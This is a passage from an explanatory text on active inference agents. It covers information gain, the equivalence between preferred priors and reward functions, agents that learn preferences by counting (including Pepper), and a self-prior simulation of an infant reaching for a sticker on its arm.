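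Heins and colleagues replaced the pictures with patches of moving dots. In each patch, some of the dots moved together up, right, down or left, while the others moved at random. The researchers could vary the percentage that moved together, called the coherence. The agent had to infer both the direction in each patch and the scene that the patches made up together, and either inference could be hard. Lower coherence makes each glance less informative. For an agent that thinks the four directions equally likely, a glance that always gives the right direction provides ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of information. A glance that is right 70% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other directions, provides 0.446 nats on average, and one that is right 40% of the time provides 0.054. With such weak evidence, the agent has to keep watching the same patch or find a better one.

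Human observers judge the direction of the moving dots faster and more accurately when coherence is high. The simulated agents' reaction times also depended on the noise in the dots, and the agents moved their eyes to gather information. This is modest support, because a model can match a known pattern for many reasons. Heins and colleagues give more weight to behaviours that nobody had yet looked for in people, which they offer as predictions for new experiments.

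### A bacterium that learns what it needs

Scene construction depends mostly on state information. Tschantz and colleagues studied an agent that must learn its model from experience, so its actions determine what it can learn from. They simulated a bacterium performing chemotaxis, which means moving in response to a chemical in its surroundings. They chose this as a simple behaviour for comparing ways of selecting actions during learning, not as a realistic account of bacteria.

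Agents that pursued only their preferred observations learned models of only the parts of the environment that mattered to their behaviour. But some settled too early on a poor model, a problem Tschantz and colleagues call a "bad bootstrap". An agent with little data makes a wrong prediction and acts on it. It then collects only the data that its action produces, so nothing corrects the mistake.

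The infant's muscle command can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the first attempt fails by bad luck and the estimated success rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The infant also knows an old movement that works half the time. If it chooses by preference alone, it will always use the old movement and never find out that the new one works nine times in ten. The parameter information gain from a second attempt is 0.137 nats, which is enough to make the infant try again if it prefers success to failure by a factor of less than about 2.3. An infant with a stronger preference would keep using the old movement unless the randomness of the softmax led it to try the new command.

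Agents that pursued only information avoided the trap and learned accurate, comprehensive models. However, much of the data they collected had no bearing on their behaviour, and Tschantz and colleagues doubt that this approach would scale to complex environments. The active inference agents, which pursued both information and preferred observations, avoided bad bootstraps and learned smaller models suited to action from relatively few interactions. Their models also misrepresented the environment in systematic ways, and Tschantz and colleagues argue that the agents did well partly because of these inaccuracies. The simulation shows that a good balance between the two aims exists in one small environment. The muscle example suggests that the balance also depends on how strong the preferences are, which the designer must choose because the formula does not specify it.

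### Neural networks that avoid information

In problems larger than the bacterium's, agents have to estimate the information gain with neural networks, and the estimate can go badly wrong. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built such an agent in stages and tested it in dSprites, a simple image environment with four actions. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions. Only the agents that maximised reward solved the task.

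Champion and colleagues compared two agents that each had an encoder, a decoder, a dynamics network and a critic. One maximised reward and the other minimised expected free energy, so they differed only in the information term. The reward-maximising agent's dynamics network was much more certain overall. The other agent's network was confident only about the action "down", which suggests that this agent chose "down" repeatedly and gathered too little data about the other actions. The reward-maximising agent, which solved the task, kept choosing "left" and "right".

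The cause was that the information term favoured making the outputs of the encoder and the dynamics network as close as possible, whereas a proper information gain favours a large expected divergence between them. Repeating one action brings the outputs closer because the dynamics network soon learns to predict that action's results well. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the other actions had negative expected rewards.

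A supporter of active inference can reply that the failure counts against the implementation, not the definition, because this agent was not maximising information gain. Its information term rewarded a close match between prediction and observation, much as the complexity term does in variational free energy. The reply is sound, and the bacterium did explore well when its score combined information with preference. But correcting the sign would not remove every difficulty. Early in training, the two networks may disagree because both are inaccurate, and the agent would treat their errors as something to learn. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the information term in deep active inference remains an open question.

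### Curiosity in infants

Roboticists have taken up this idea, for example in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025). It is hard to test whether real infants explore this way, partly because researchers measure curiosity differently. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and Gerstner (2023) found no single, widely accepted definition of curiosity.

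Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, then built the same mechanisms into artificial recurrent networks. During training, the networks could choose among 20 cognitive tasks under physical constraints modelled on the brain's. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2026) reprints in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, the trained networks matched features of human synaptic development and adult brain architecture, and they could combine learned skills in new ways.

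The study seems to have measured curiosity by the rate of learning. A machine-written Chinese news brief, DoNews' *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化*, describes eye-movement data from the infants and a threshold on the rate of learning that made the networks switch tasks. It says the most curious networks developed to the equivalent of about age 20, while the least curious stopped at about nine. If the brief is right, the study tested learning progress, or how quickly a learner has been improving. Expected free energy's information gain is instead a forecast from the learner's own model. An infant has made no progress with a toy it has never touched, but the toy's expected information gain may be high. Bownds also cautions that networks with some brain-like properties do not show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm.

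Learning progress has other support. Altmann and colleagues (2024) describe computational models in which it predicted when infants would look and look away, beyond what predictability or surprise could explain. *Guiding Curiosity* (2026) reports a study of young children playing freely with new toys. It distinguishes improvement in performance from information gain, because earlier studies had measured learning progress in different ways and might have been studying two processes.

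The benefits of choosing one's own information are also uncertain. Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning*, found no evidence that choosing their own information helped infants aged 20 to 23 months learn new words. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They measured information gain as the average novelty of the transitions players observed, which is close to parameter information gain. This measure rose with exploration progress in both children and adults, but children's progress was more strongly related to the variety of states they visited and their influence over the environment.

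## The preference-satisfying part and what "without external reward" means

Unlike information gain, the preference term can give the infant a reason to keep pulling at the sticker, provided the infant's preferred prior makes a bare arm more probable than an arm with a sticker on it. But a programmer who writes that prior may be doing much the same thing as one who awards a point for touching the sticker.

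### Preferences written as probabilities

Tschantz and colleagues give blood at 37 °C as an example of a preferred observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred prior is a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A reading of 36 °C is then 7.4 times less probable than one of 37 °C. A reading of 35 °C is about 3,000 times less probable, which makes it very surprising under this prior, and an agent at that temperature can lower the surprise by warming itself up. It behaves as if it had predicted 37 °C and were making the prediction come true.

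The narrower the curve, the more strongly the agent prefers temperatures close to 37 °C. With a standard deviation of a whole degree, 37 °C would be only 1.6 times as probable as 36 °C, and the agent would tolerate 36 °C more readily.

The agent bases its actual forecast, q(o | π), on evidence, so it does not expect to be warm just because it prefers warmth. In many models the preferred prior stays fixed while the agent learns, so a person modeled this way would not come to prefer being cold after staying in cold water.

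### Turning a reward into a preference and back

Any reward r(o) on a finite set of observations has a matching preferred prior:

p̃(o) = exp( r(o) ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp( r(o′) ).

Taking logarithms gives

ln p̃(o) = r(o) − ln Z.

Z is the same for every observation, so the preference term equals the expected reward minus a constant, which makes no difference to the softmax over policies. To turn preferences back into a reward, the designer sets r(o) = ln p̃(o) + c, for any number c. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, also note that log preferences are defined only up to an additive constant. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, treat the log preference as a utility, which makes the preference term the expected utility of classical decision theory.

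The rat in the T-shaped maze had log preferences of 2 for food, 0 for the cue and −2 for an empty arm. If these numbers had been rewards, the conversion would run as follows:

| Observation | Reward | Preferred prior | Log of the preferred prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 0.867 | −0.14 |
| Cue | 0 | 0.117 | −2.14 |
| Empty arm | −2 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

Each entry in the last column is the reward minus 2.14, which is ln Z.

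The equivalence has limits. If the number of possible observations is infinite, the exponentials of their rewards must have a finite sum, so a game score with no ceiling has no matching preferred prior. The policies being compared must also be equally long. A rat that receives rewards does better by finding food twice (a total of 4) than by finding it once and stopping (2), but with log preferences the totals are −0.29 and −0.14, so stopping scores higher. Finally, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in expected free energy it doubles the weight of preferences relative to information. An infant that preferred the blank 1.3 times as much as each signal would look at its arm, but would not if its log preferences were doubled.

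Rewards in reinforcement learning often depend on the state and the action, not on an observation. For this case, Mazzaglia and colleagues describe adding a variable for whether the agent is acting optimally and setting the probability that it is to exp( r(s, a) ), which works if no reward is above zero. An active inference agent can then use the log of this probability in place of a log preference. Some researchers have used this conversion to run active inference agents on reward functions written for reinforcement learning.

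### Is a preferred prior a reward by another name?

The case for saying so rests on three premises:

1. An agent driven by expected free energy receives no reward signal.
2. It still has a preferred prior, because the preference term needs one.
3. A preferred prior is equivalent to a reward function, so a designer who writes the prior has in effect written a reward.

If all three hold, the agent receives no external reward signal, but someone else has still decided what counts as doing well.

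Many active inference agents receive a reward signal. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers who use reinforcement learning environments commonly take the environment's reward as the agent's preferred observation. In *Scaling active inference*, for example, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a separate sensory channel for reward, trained a network to predict what would arrive on it, and computed the preference term from those predictions alone.

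Sajid and colleagues reply that reward is one more observation, like a colour or a touch, which an agent may prefer or be indifferent to. When they removed the reward from FrozenLake, a small grid world used to test reinforcement learning, the active inference agent still explored to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from rewards, did not. A reinforcement learning agent with Bayesian beliefs about its world behaved much like the active inference agent. The simulation supports the claim that the theory needs no special reward channel, but an agent whose only preference is for a high reading on such a channel still gets its goal from whoever built the channel.

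Flat preferences are an exception to the claim that the agent must have a preferred prior, because they have no influence on its choice of policy. Sajid and colleagues therefore say that an agent does not always need prior preferences, because policies also differ in the information they bring. The drawback is that the agent acts at random once it has mastered its world. A flat prior is not entirely neutral either. Flat preferences over observations and over states led the infant to different actions, so a designer has to choose between them.

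The equivalence is hard to dispute, and some researchers use it. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) learns a preferred prior from an expert's behaviour, which immediately gives it a reward function. Sajid and colleagues accept that the distinction between rewards and preferences is "in one sense" false. They add that an agent maximising reward spends all its time in the best state, whereas an agent matching a preferred prior visits states in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

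The infant with preferences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 shows where this difference comes from. A policy that always produces the blank has a preference term of −0.511. A policy that produces the three observations in the preferred proportions has a worse preference term, −0.950, although its risk is zero. Its risk is lower because risk includes a bonus for varied observations, and that bonus is part of the information gain. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026), which favours a rival theory, similarly splits the free energy principle into a drive for varied states and a reward equal to the log of the target distribution. So the full score differs from expected reward, but the preferred prior on its own works as a reward function.

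A preferred prior also brings the same design problems as a reward function. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a dishwashing robot and has to weigh the number of clean dishes against breakages, energy use and noise. The weights are arbitrary, and they may be wrong if the robot moves to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses. An engineer who wrote a preferred prior for the robot would have to choose the same weights as relative probabilities. Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of defining rewards, and they ask whether an agent controlling a thermostat should earn reward only for turning the heating on in winter. A preference for a room at 20 °C works in both winter and summer, but so would a reward for a room at 20 °C, because the improvement comes from specifying the outcome instead of the action.

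Torresan and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by comparing four agents in a grid world, varying how strongly each agent preferred the target and whether it had intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. Designers of reinforcement learning agents face a similar choice when they add small rewards along the route to a goal.

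### The reply from the body

Sajid and colleagues also object that explaining behaviour by reward is circular. A person goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person goes to the café. Explaining behaviour by preferences can be circular in the same way if the only evidence for a preferred prior is the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Preferences grounded in the body avoid this circularity and provide the best reply to the whole argument. According to Sajid and colleagues, the value of an outcome depends on the creature that observes it, not on the environment alone. Sea water, for example, suits a cod but would kill a goldfish. Sweeney and colleagues describe preferred observations as those characteristic of the kind of system the agent is. An animal whose blood was often at 30 °C or 45 °C would not survive long, so its preferred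 temperature can be checked without relying on what it chooses to do. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied such preferences. If so, nobody set the animal a task, and calling its preferred prior an external criterion seems strained.

This reply works best for a few vital quantities. A sticker on a child's arm does not threaten its survival, and survival does not explain a taste for coffee. Reinforcement learning researchers can also make the same reply about rewards. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define extrinsic rewards as fixed "by design or nature" and count sugar in the mouth as one. On that definition, a criterion can be set by evolution and still not be the animal's own.

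The reply is weakest for robots. A robot with an empty battery stops, but an engineer can recharge it, and it has lost nothing it was maintaining. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. A control system constantly compares its state with a target, and a reinforcement learning agent can judge a whole course of action by its later consequences, but people set the standards for both. Rafiee and Sutton credit active inference with moving towards standards that depend more on the agent. They conclude, however, that no existing method has full autonomy, in which the standards arise from the agent's need to maintain itself. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates.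 The paper applies the same criticism to reward functions, even though Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

So the argument largely holds for artificial agents with fixed preferences. Kim and colleagues, who work within active inference, accept its main point, writing that removing the reward signal does not show that an agent has generated its own goals, because the preferred prior is usually fixed in advance.

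### Where the value is computed and who sets the criterion

Part of the disagreement arises because many authors use "external" and "extrinsic" as synonyms. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, found that psychologists' accounts of intrinsic motivation were sometimes inconsistent and not precise enough to build into a machine. Their follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, separates the location of a motive (external or internal) from its kind (extrinsic or intrinsic). A child who does homework to avoid punishment by its parents has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who does it in the hope of getting a dream job has an internal but still extrinsic motive, since the homework is only a means to something else. A child who does it because they enjoy the mathematics has an internal and intrinsic motive.

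Oudeyer and Kaplan call a machine's motive intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about. Searching for surprising situations is intrinsically motivated by this definition, but searching for food to keep the metabolism in balance is not, because the measure has to refer specifically to energy. A preference for blood at 37 °C is therefore internal but extrinsic, even if it evolved. More simply, Kim and colleagues classify a value as internal or external by where it is computed, and as intrinsic or extrinsic by who sets the criterion.

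They also adopt a distinction between homeostatic and heterostatic motives. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* describes a homeostatic motive as one that keeps an organism in a comfort zone of predictable states, and a heterostatic motive, such as curiosity, as one that draws it out. The paper argues that the two can cooperate, because exploring enlarges the comfort zone. These distinctions place three common drives as follows:

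| Drive | Where the value is computed | Who sets the criterion | Keeping a state or seeking change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a video game | External: the game | Extrinsic: the game's designer | Neither, since more is always better |
| Battery held at 50% | Internal: the robot compares its charge with 50% | Extrinsic: the robot's designer | Homeostatic |
| Information gain | Internal: the agent compares its beliefs | Intrinsic: the agent's own model | Heterostatic |

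If a designer gives the agent the game score as an observation and writes a preferred prior that favours high scores, the agent computes the value itself, but the designer still sets the criterion. Treating reward as one more observation therefore makes the drive internal but not intrinsic.

A programmer has to install information gain as the agent's criterion, but it is still intrinsic because the programmer chooses a rule without naming any observation as good. How well an observation scores then depends on what the agent already believes. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) presents active inference as independent of extrinsic rewards at its core, but finds that other intrinsic motives can replace expected free energy while much of the machinery for inference and action stays the same. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that if every goal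 needs a further goal to explain it, the explanation never ends, so they assume a single permanent objective. Something outside the agent has to supply that objective.

Papers on active inference often call the preference term "extrinsic value" even when the agent receives no reward, which obscures this distinction. The label fits *Scaling active inference*, where the agent's preferences concerned an actual reward signal. It is misleading for an agent that learned its preferences from its own sensations, so Kim and colleagues call the term "homeostatic value" instead. That name suits preferences about body temperature or battery charge, but not a preference for ever higher scores.

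### Fixed, flat and learned preferences

Experiments on agents without external reward differ in where the preferred prior comes from. With fixed preferences, a designer decides which observations are good, such as food for the rat. "Without external reward" then means only that the agent receives no outside signal of how well it is doing. With flat preferences, the designer favours no observation and the agent acts on information gain alone.

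An agent with learned preferences builds its preferred prior from its own observations. Kim and colleagues point out that agents with the same program can then come to prefer different things because their experiences differ. The designer no longer specifies the agent's goals but still chooses the rule for learning them and, in a simulation, usually the experiences the agent learns from.

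## Preferences learned from experience

The simplest way for an agent to learn preferences is to count what it observes and prefer what it has observed most often. Every possible observation starts with the same count, so the agent initially has no preference among them. Each time the agent makes an observation, that observation's count goes up by one, and its preferred probability is its share of the total. Papers call this a Dirichlet update because a Dirichlet distribution can represent beliefs based on such counts.

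Take the infant that can look at its arm after a touch or keep still. Suppose that each new touch lands on a random side, so that looking always offers 0.368 nats of information, and that the precision is 1. The tally then changes the infant's behaviour as follows:

| Observed so far | Counts ("left", "right", blank) | Probability of looking after the next touch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 0.59 |
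| One "left" | 2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| One blank | 1, 1, 2 | 0.42 |
| Nine blanks | 1, 1, 10 | 0.13 |

A single observation can make the infant more likely to keep still or more likely to look. If it happens to keep still, it observes a blank, which makes blanks slightly more attractive and keeping still more likely next time. If it happens to look, it becomes more likely to look again.

When there is no information to gain, each action leads to one certain observation, and the precision is 1, this process is the same as a textbook model called Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Choosing an action is like drawing a ball because the softmax makes each action as probable as its observation's share of the tally. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the proportion of red eventually settles at a value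 that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two agents running the same program can therefore develop opposite preferences through luck in their first few choices.

### An agent that prefers the hole

Sajid and colleagues saw something close to this in their version of FrozenLake, a grid of nine squares with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. The agent cannot leave either square once it reaches it. They replaced the agent's preferences with a tally that had a count of 1 for every outcome. In some runs the agent repeatedly fell into the hole and came to prefer holes, while in others it kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that.

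In another version, the agent had to learn how the lake worked while it was forming its preferences. Every square then offered parameter information, which gave the agent a reason to visit them all, but after five episodes it was going straight to the hole and staying there.

Sajid and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because they define success as learning a consistent set of behaviours and keeping to it, which a hole-seeking agent does. They also argue that an agent can achieve the outcomes it often meets, so preferring them helps it remain viable in its environment. This argument suits animals better than machines. An animal that falls into a deadly hole stops adding to its tally, so the tally of a living animal leaves out the worst outcomes. But a robot stuck in a ditch with its camera still running would record the ditch thousands of times.

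### How Pepper works

A model of a nine-square lake fits into small tables. In 2021 Noor Sajid and others published Pepper, which learns preferences by the same kind of counting but uses neural networks as its generative model. It is unrelated to the humanoid robot of the same name. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction*, a 2024 review, describes Pepper as a way for an agent to develop preferences and act on them without any extrinsic reward signal.

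Pepper first trains a world model, a recurrent state-space model of the kind described earlier. To gather varied data, the agent explores with Plan2Explore, which gives it an internal reward for going where the predictions of several networks differ. Pepper then freezes the networks' weights. The agent no longer learns how the world works, so any later change in its behaviour must come from its preferences or its surroundings.

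The preferences start flat. At each time step, the agent plans afresh, scoring imagined sequences of actions up to 15 steps ahead. When the preferences concern states, the score for one future moment is

G(π) = Σ q(s | π) H( p(o | s) ) + KL( q(s | π) ‖ p̃(s) ) − parameter information gain.

The terms of the expected free energy are ambiguity, risk over states, and information gain about the model's parameters. The agent estimates the information gain from the disagreement between networks. At the end of the episode, it adds the states it visited to its tally, which then supplies the preferred prior p̃(s) for the next episode.

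Flat preferences therefore leave the agent to explore, and exploring gives it experience to count. The balance between the two drives then shifts toward the learned preferences. The networks are no longer training, so their disagreement about a given state does not shrink when the agent returns to it, while the counts and their influence on the score keep growing.

Learned preferences can grow quickly. In one published set of runs, an episode lasted 100 steps and the agent's internal state had 50 variables, each with 64 possible values. Suppose each step adds one to the count for a variable's current value. If a variable keeps the same value for a whole episode, that value's count rises from 1 to 101, and the agent now prefers it to a value it has never met by ln 101, or 4.6 nats. By comparison, a cue that completely settles a fifty-fifty question is worth only 0.69 nats. The preference also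 fades slowly. After ten such episodes, the agent would need 1,000 steps with a different value before it had no preference between the two.

### Counting states or counting outcomes

Pepper can keep its tally over hidden states or over observations (also called outcomes), and the choice affects what the agent learns to prefer. For example, an agent on the nine-square lake might spend most of its time in a hole on the sixth square before the hole moves to the eighth. An agent that has been counting the observation "in a hole" then has reason to seek out the hole in its new place, while one that has been counting positions will return to the sixth square, which is now ice.

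Because the agent counts states, the planner doesn't have to decode images. But the states come from a trained network and have no labels, so a person can't easily tell what the agent has come to prefer. The agent also counts the states it inferred, including those it inferred wrongly.

Kim and colleagues consider this the earlier work most similar to their own, but they count observations instead, because learned preferences over observations fit into the same formula as fixed ones, such as a preferred battery level. In their view, preferences over internal states had not allowed learned and fixed preferences to be combined explicitly.

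### Lakes that keep changing

Pepper's designers tested it on FrozenLake without the reward. The agent could tell ice, holes and goals apart, but it received no signal that a goal was better than a hole. They varied how often the map changed, which they called volatility, using settings of 0% (never), 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% (every step). They repeated each condition with ten random seeds.

Exploration was measured as the Hausdorff distance between the agent's routes, which is the largest distance from any position on one route to the nearest position on the other. Identical routes have a distance of zero, and higher values mean that the agent varies its routes more. If an agent walks along the top row of a four-by-four grid in one episode and down the left-hand column in another, the distance is three squares, because the far end of the row is three squares from the column.

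In a constant world, the agents formed confident preferences and settled into habits that satisfied them. Exploration was greatest at 50% volatility. When the map changed often enough, the agents visited many states about equally often, so their preferences stayed uncertain and information continued to guide their choices. At 100%, the agents went back to preferred states. One possible reason is that when the map changes at every step, the agents learn about as much from one route as from another, so even a weak preference can determine their choice.

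The Hausdorff distance is a rough measure of exploration. It depends on the single position farthest from the other route, so one detour can count as much as an entirely different path. It also measures variety rather than learning, so an agent wandering at random would score well. The constant world is hard to compare with the volatile ones because its agents always started from the same square, while agents in the volatile worlds started from a new one each time. Different starting squares make routes differ even if the agents' preferences do not. The volatile worlds can still be compared with each other, so the fall in exploration at 100% is the more informative result.

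### Staying beside the wall

Pepper agents were also tested in TileWorld, a simulated three-dimensional room that each agent sees from its own position. They came to prefer looking at grey walls and stayed beside them.

An agent that learns its preferences by counting observations is likely to end up preferring the sight of a plain wall. Walls surround the room, so an agent that moves about without a goal will often face one. From close up, a plain wall fills the view and looks much the same after a small step or turn, so the agent can count the same observation many times in a row. A uniform grey surface is probably also easy for the model to predict, and if so the ambiguity term favours it too. The learned preference and the ambiguity term then both favour staying, which adds more grey to the tally.

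An agent that learns its preferences from frequency comes to prefer whatever is common and easy to predict, whether or not it is useful. The wall gives the agent no food, battery charge or new information. This is a mild form of the dark-room problem, the worry that an agent that avoids surprise would find a dark room and stay there. The information-seeking part of G did not prevent the problem here, although it might in a richer environment or with a slower tally.

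How often something is observed carries some information about its value. People tend to like things more after encountering them often (the mere-exposure effect), and for an animal in a stable habitat, familiar things are often safe. An infant, for example, would do well to prefer its usual body temperature. But counting observations gives the same weight to a vital quantity like this as to the colour of a wall that happened to fill the view.

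The habit could become more entrenched in an agent that continued to train its model. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulated agents with several bodily needs and increased the weight they gave to one. These agents visited a narrower range of bodily states and learned little about the levels they rarely visited. The added weight helped agents that had been struggling to survive but reduced survival among those that had been coping. The agents did not learn their preferences from counts. If they had, their narrower experience would also have strengthened the preference that caused it, and they would have known less and less about the alternatives they were neglecting.

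### What the designer gives up

Sajid and colleagues, who designed Pepper, name the loss of control as a limitation of their method. A person can use a reward signal to tell an agent what to do, and removing the signal removes that means of control. The researchers agree that it is clearly undesirable for an agent to "develop ulterior motives" when someone wants the Frisbee fetched.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* raises the related problem of an agent and a user whose preferences don't match. Its example is education, where learning can be unpleasant in the short term and pay off later. A tutoring program that learned its preferences by counting would be poorly suited to this, because if most of its past sessions had been easy and pleasant, it would try to make later ones the same.

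The designer can still influence the agent's preferences by choosing its early experiences, since these affect the tally most, or by starting the tally with unequal counts. If the Frisbee begins with a count of 100 and the hole with a count of 1, the agent would have to fall into the hole 99 times, without once finding the Frisbee, before it liked them equally. The designer also sets the learning rate, which is how much each observation adds to the tally. Kim and colleagues expect that a high rate would make an agent respond almost compulsively to minor changes, and that a low one would leave it indifferent to new stimuli. These are indirect ways of setting a goal, and their effects are harder to predict than those of a reward for finding the Frisbee. Learning preferences from an expert, as in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, keeps a person more directly involved.

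A later variant of Pepper learns preferences differently. At the end of each episode, the agent mixes a random 30% of its real memories with imagined ones. One network then selects which of these to attend to, and another stores the result as the new preferences. Both networks train to maximise the entropy of the preferences, which spreads them out. In a constant world, the variant's preferences were still shifting in the last episode, whereas Pepper's grew stronger with exposure. The variant also explored more at volatilities of 50% and 75%. But spreading preferences out makes them weaker, so a rule that keeps an agent from fixating on a wall also makes it less likely to develop any lasting goal.

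Few researchers have worked on this problem. Torresan and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that how to specify preferences had received "hardly any attention", and they left learning preferences from counts to future work. Kim and colleagues learn preferences with a density model of the agent's own sensations, which they call the self-prior. Their formula has separate places for learned preferences and for fixed ones that the agent needs to survive, so a designer could in principle let a robot acquire its own habits while still requiring it to recharge. They left out the fixed preferences in their experiments to see what the learned ones would do alone.

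## Reaching for a mark on the body: the self-prior

Pepper agents came to prefer grey walls because they had seen so much of them. Kim and colleagues apply the same principle, that an agent prefers what it has often sensed, to the agent's own body. An infant normally has no sticker on its arm, so a sticker produces unfamiliar sensations. If the infant prefers familiar ones, it has a reason to act. Kim and colleagues compare their simulation to a 1986 experiment in which researchers placed a silent toy on a blind infant's body to see whether the infant would reach for it.

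The self-prior is a preferred prior that gives each sensation a probability according to how often the agent has had it. It changes with the agent's experience and contains no instruction about stickers or reaching.

### Fixed preferences, familiarity and information gain

Kim and colleagues divide each observation into two parts. The part o_E contains readings that the agent must keep within limits to survive, such as battery charge. The part o_I contains sensations that can vary harmlessly, such as the pattern of touch on an arm. If the two parts are independent, the preferred prior is the product p̃(o_E) p̃(o_I), and its logarithm is a sum. The score then has three main terms:

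G(π) ≈ − Σ q(o_E | π) ln p̃(o_E) − Σ q(o_I | π) ln p̃(o_I) − information gain.

The first sum covers the fixed preferences. The second uses the self-prior to measure familiarity. The full formula also gives a bonus for varied actions. Kim and colleagues class both familiarity and information gain as intrinsic motives, but they call familiarity homeostatic because it draws the agent back to what it knows.

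The independence assumption is a simplification because it makes an unusual touch on the arm equally unwelcome whether the battery is full or nearly empty.

### Forty possible sensations

In the first experiment, the agent's right hand can be in one of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Its left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3 and has a touch sensor at each. The three sensors can each be on or off, which gives eight touch patterns and 5 × 8 = 40 possible observations. A simulated caregiver can put a sticker on the arm, which keeps the sensor beneath it switched on. When the hand is on the sticker, the agent feels a single touch.

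At each step the hand stays still or moves one position left or right. The agent scores all 3⁴ = 81 four-step policies and picks one with the softmax.

At the start, the self-prior gives all forty observations the same probability. Every policy therefore has the same score, so the agent moves at random and ignores a sticker. The researchers next had it move at random for 10,000 steps with no sticker on the arm, a phase that roboticists call motor babbling. The agent counted its observations during this phase, and only five of the forty occurred. It feels nothing when its hand is at 0 or 4, and when its hand is over the arm, it feels a touch where the hand is.

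The following numbers are an illustration, not the paper's own. Suppose the hand spent 2,000 steps in each position and every observation began with a count of one. Each of the five familiar observations then has a probability of 2,001 / 10,040, or about 0.2, and a surprise of 1.6 nats. Each of the other 35 has a probability of 1 / 10,040, or about 0.0001, and a surprise of 9.2 nats. Now the caregiver puts a sticker at position 1 while the hand is at position 4:

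| Hand position | Where the agent feels touch | Surprise under the self-prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.2 |

The agent feels something familiar only when its hand is on the sticker. It can predict the result of every move, so the ambiguity is zero and the risk of each step equals the surprise in the table. A policy that moves the hand straight to the sticker and keeps it there has an expected free energy of 9.2 + 9.2 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 21.7 nats over four steps, allowing for rounding. A policy that never reaches the sticker has 36.9 nats. At a precision of 1, the softmax picks the direct policy 99.7% of the time, assuming a move past the last position leaves the hand where it is.

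The simulated agent's hand moved from position 4 to the sticker at position 1, and when the caregiver moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed.

In this version the sticker never comes off. When the hand covers it, the agent feels one touch under its hand, just as it would on a bare arm. This satisfies the agent's preference, which is over observations rather than the state of its body.

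### Getting used to a sticker

The researchers then left the sticker at position 3 and had the agent move at random for another 20,000 steps. Afterwards it still reached for a sticker at position 1, but it no longer reached consistently for one at position 3 and instead moved more or less at random.

This happens because, after 4,000 more steps in each position, the agent has often felt a touch at position 3 while its hand was elsewhere, and the surprise of that observation has fallen to 2.0 nats. With the hand on the sticker the surprise is 1.6 nats, so touching it gains only 0.4 nats per step. The best policy, going to the sticker and staying there, now has a probability of about 3%, compared with 1.2% if the agent chose at random among all 81 policies. A sticker at position 1 is still unfamiliar, so touching it still gains 7.6 nats per step.

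Most of the change comes early. After only 500 steps with the sticker at position 3, the gain from touching it would have fallen from 7.6 nats to 3.0.

But this result depends on the random movement. If the agent had chosen its own actions, it would have put its hand on the sticker and kept it there, and nearly every step would have added to the count for "touch under the hand", which was already familiar. It would rarely have felt the sticker with its hand elsewhere, so it would not have got used to it. An infant's preferences can't be switched off for 20,000 steps as the agent's were, but an infant might still get used to a sticker while it slept or while its hands were busy with a toy.

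### Why curiosity played no part

Information gain was zero throughout the discrete experiment. Kim and colleagues gave the agent a fixed, exact model of how its hand moves and what it feels in each state, so it had no parameter information to gain. It had no state information to gain either, because after feeling the sticker it knew where both the sticker and its hand were and could predict its next sensation with certainty.

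When the sticker was familiar, the agent ignored it. The policies barely differed in familiarity, and the agent moved at random, as expected if it had no curiosity left either. Its earlier reaching must therefore have come from the self-prior.

### A hand that moves over a forearm

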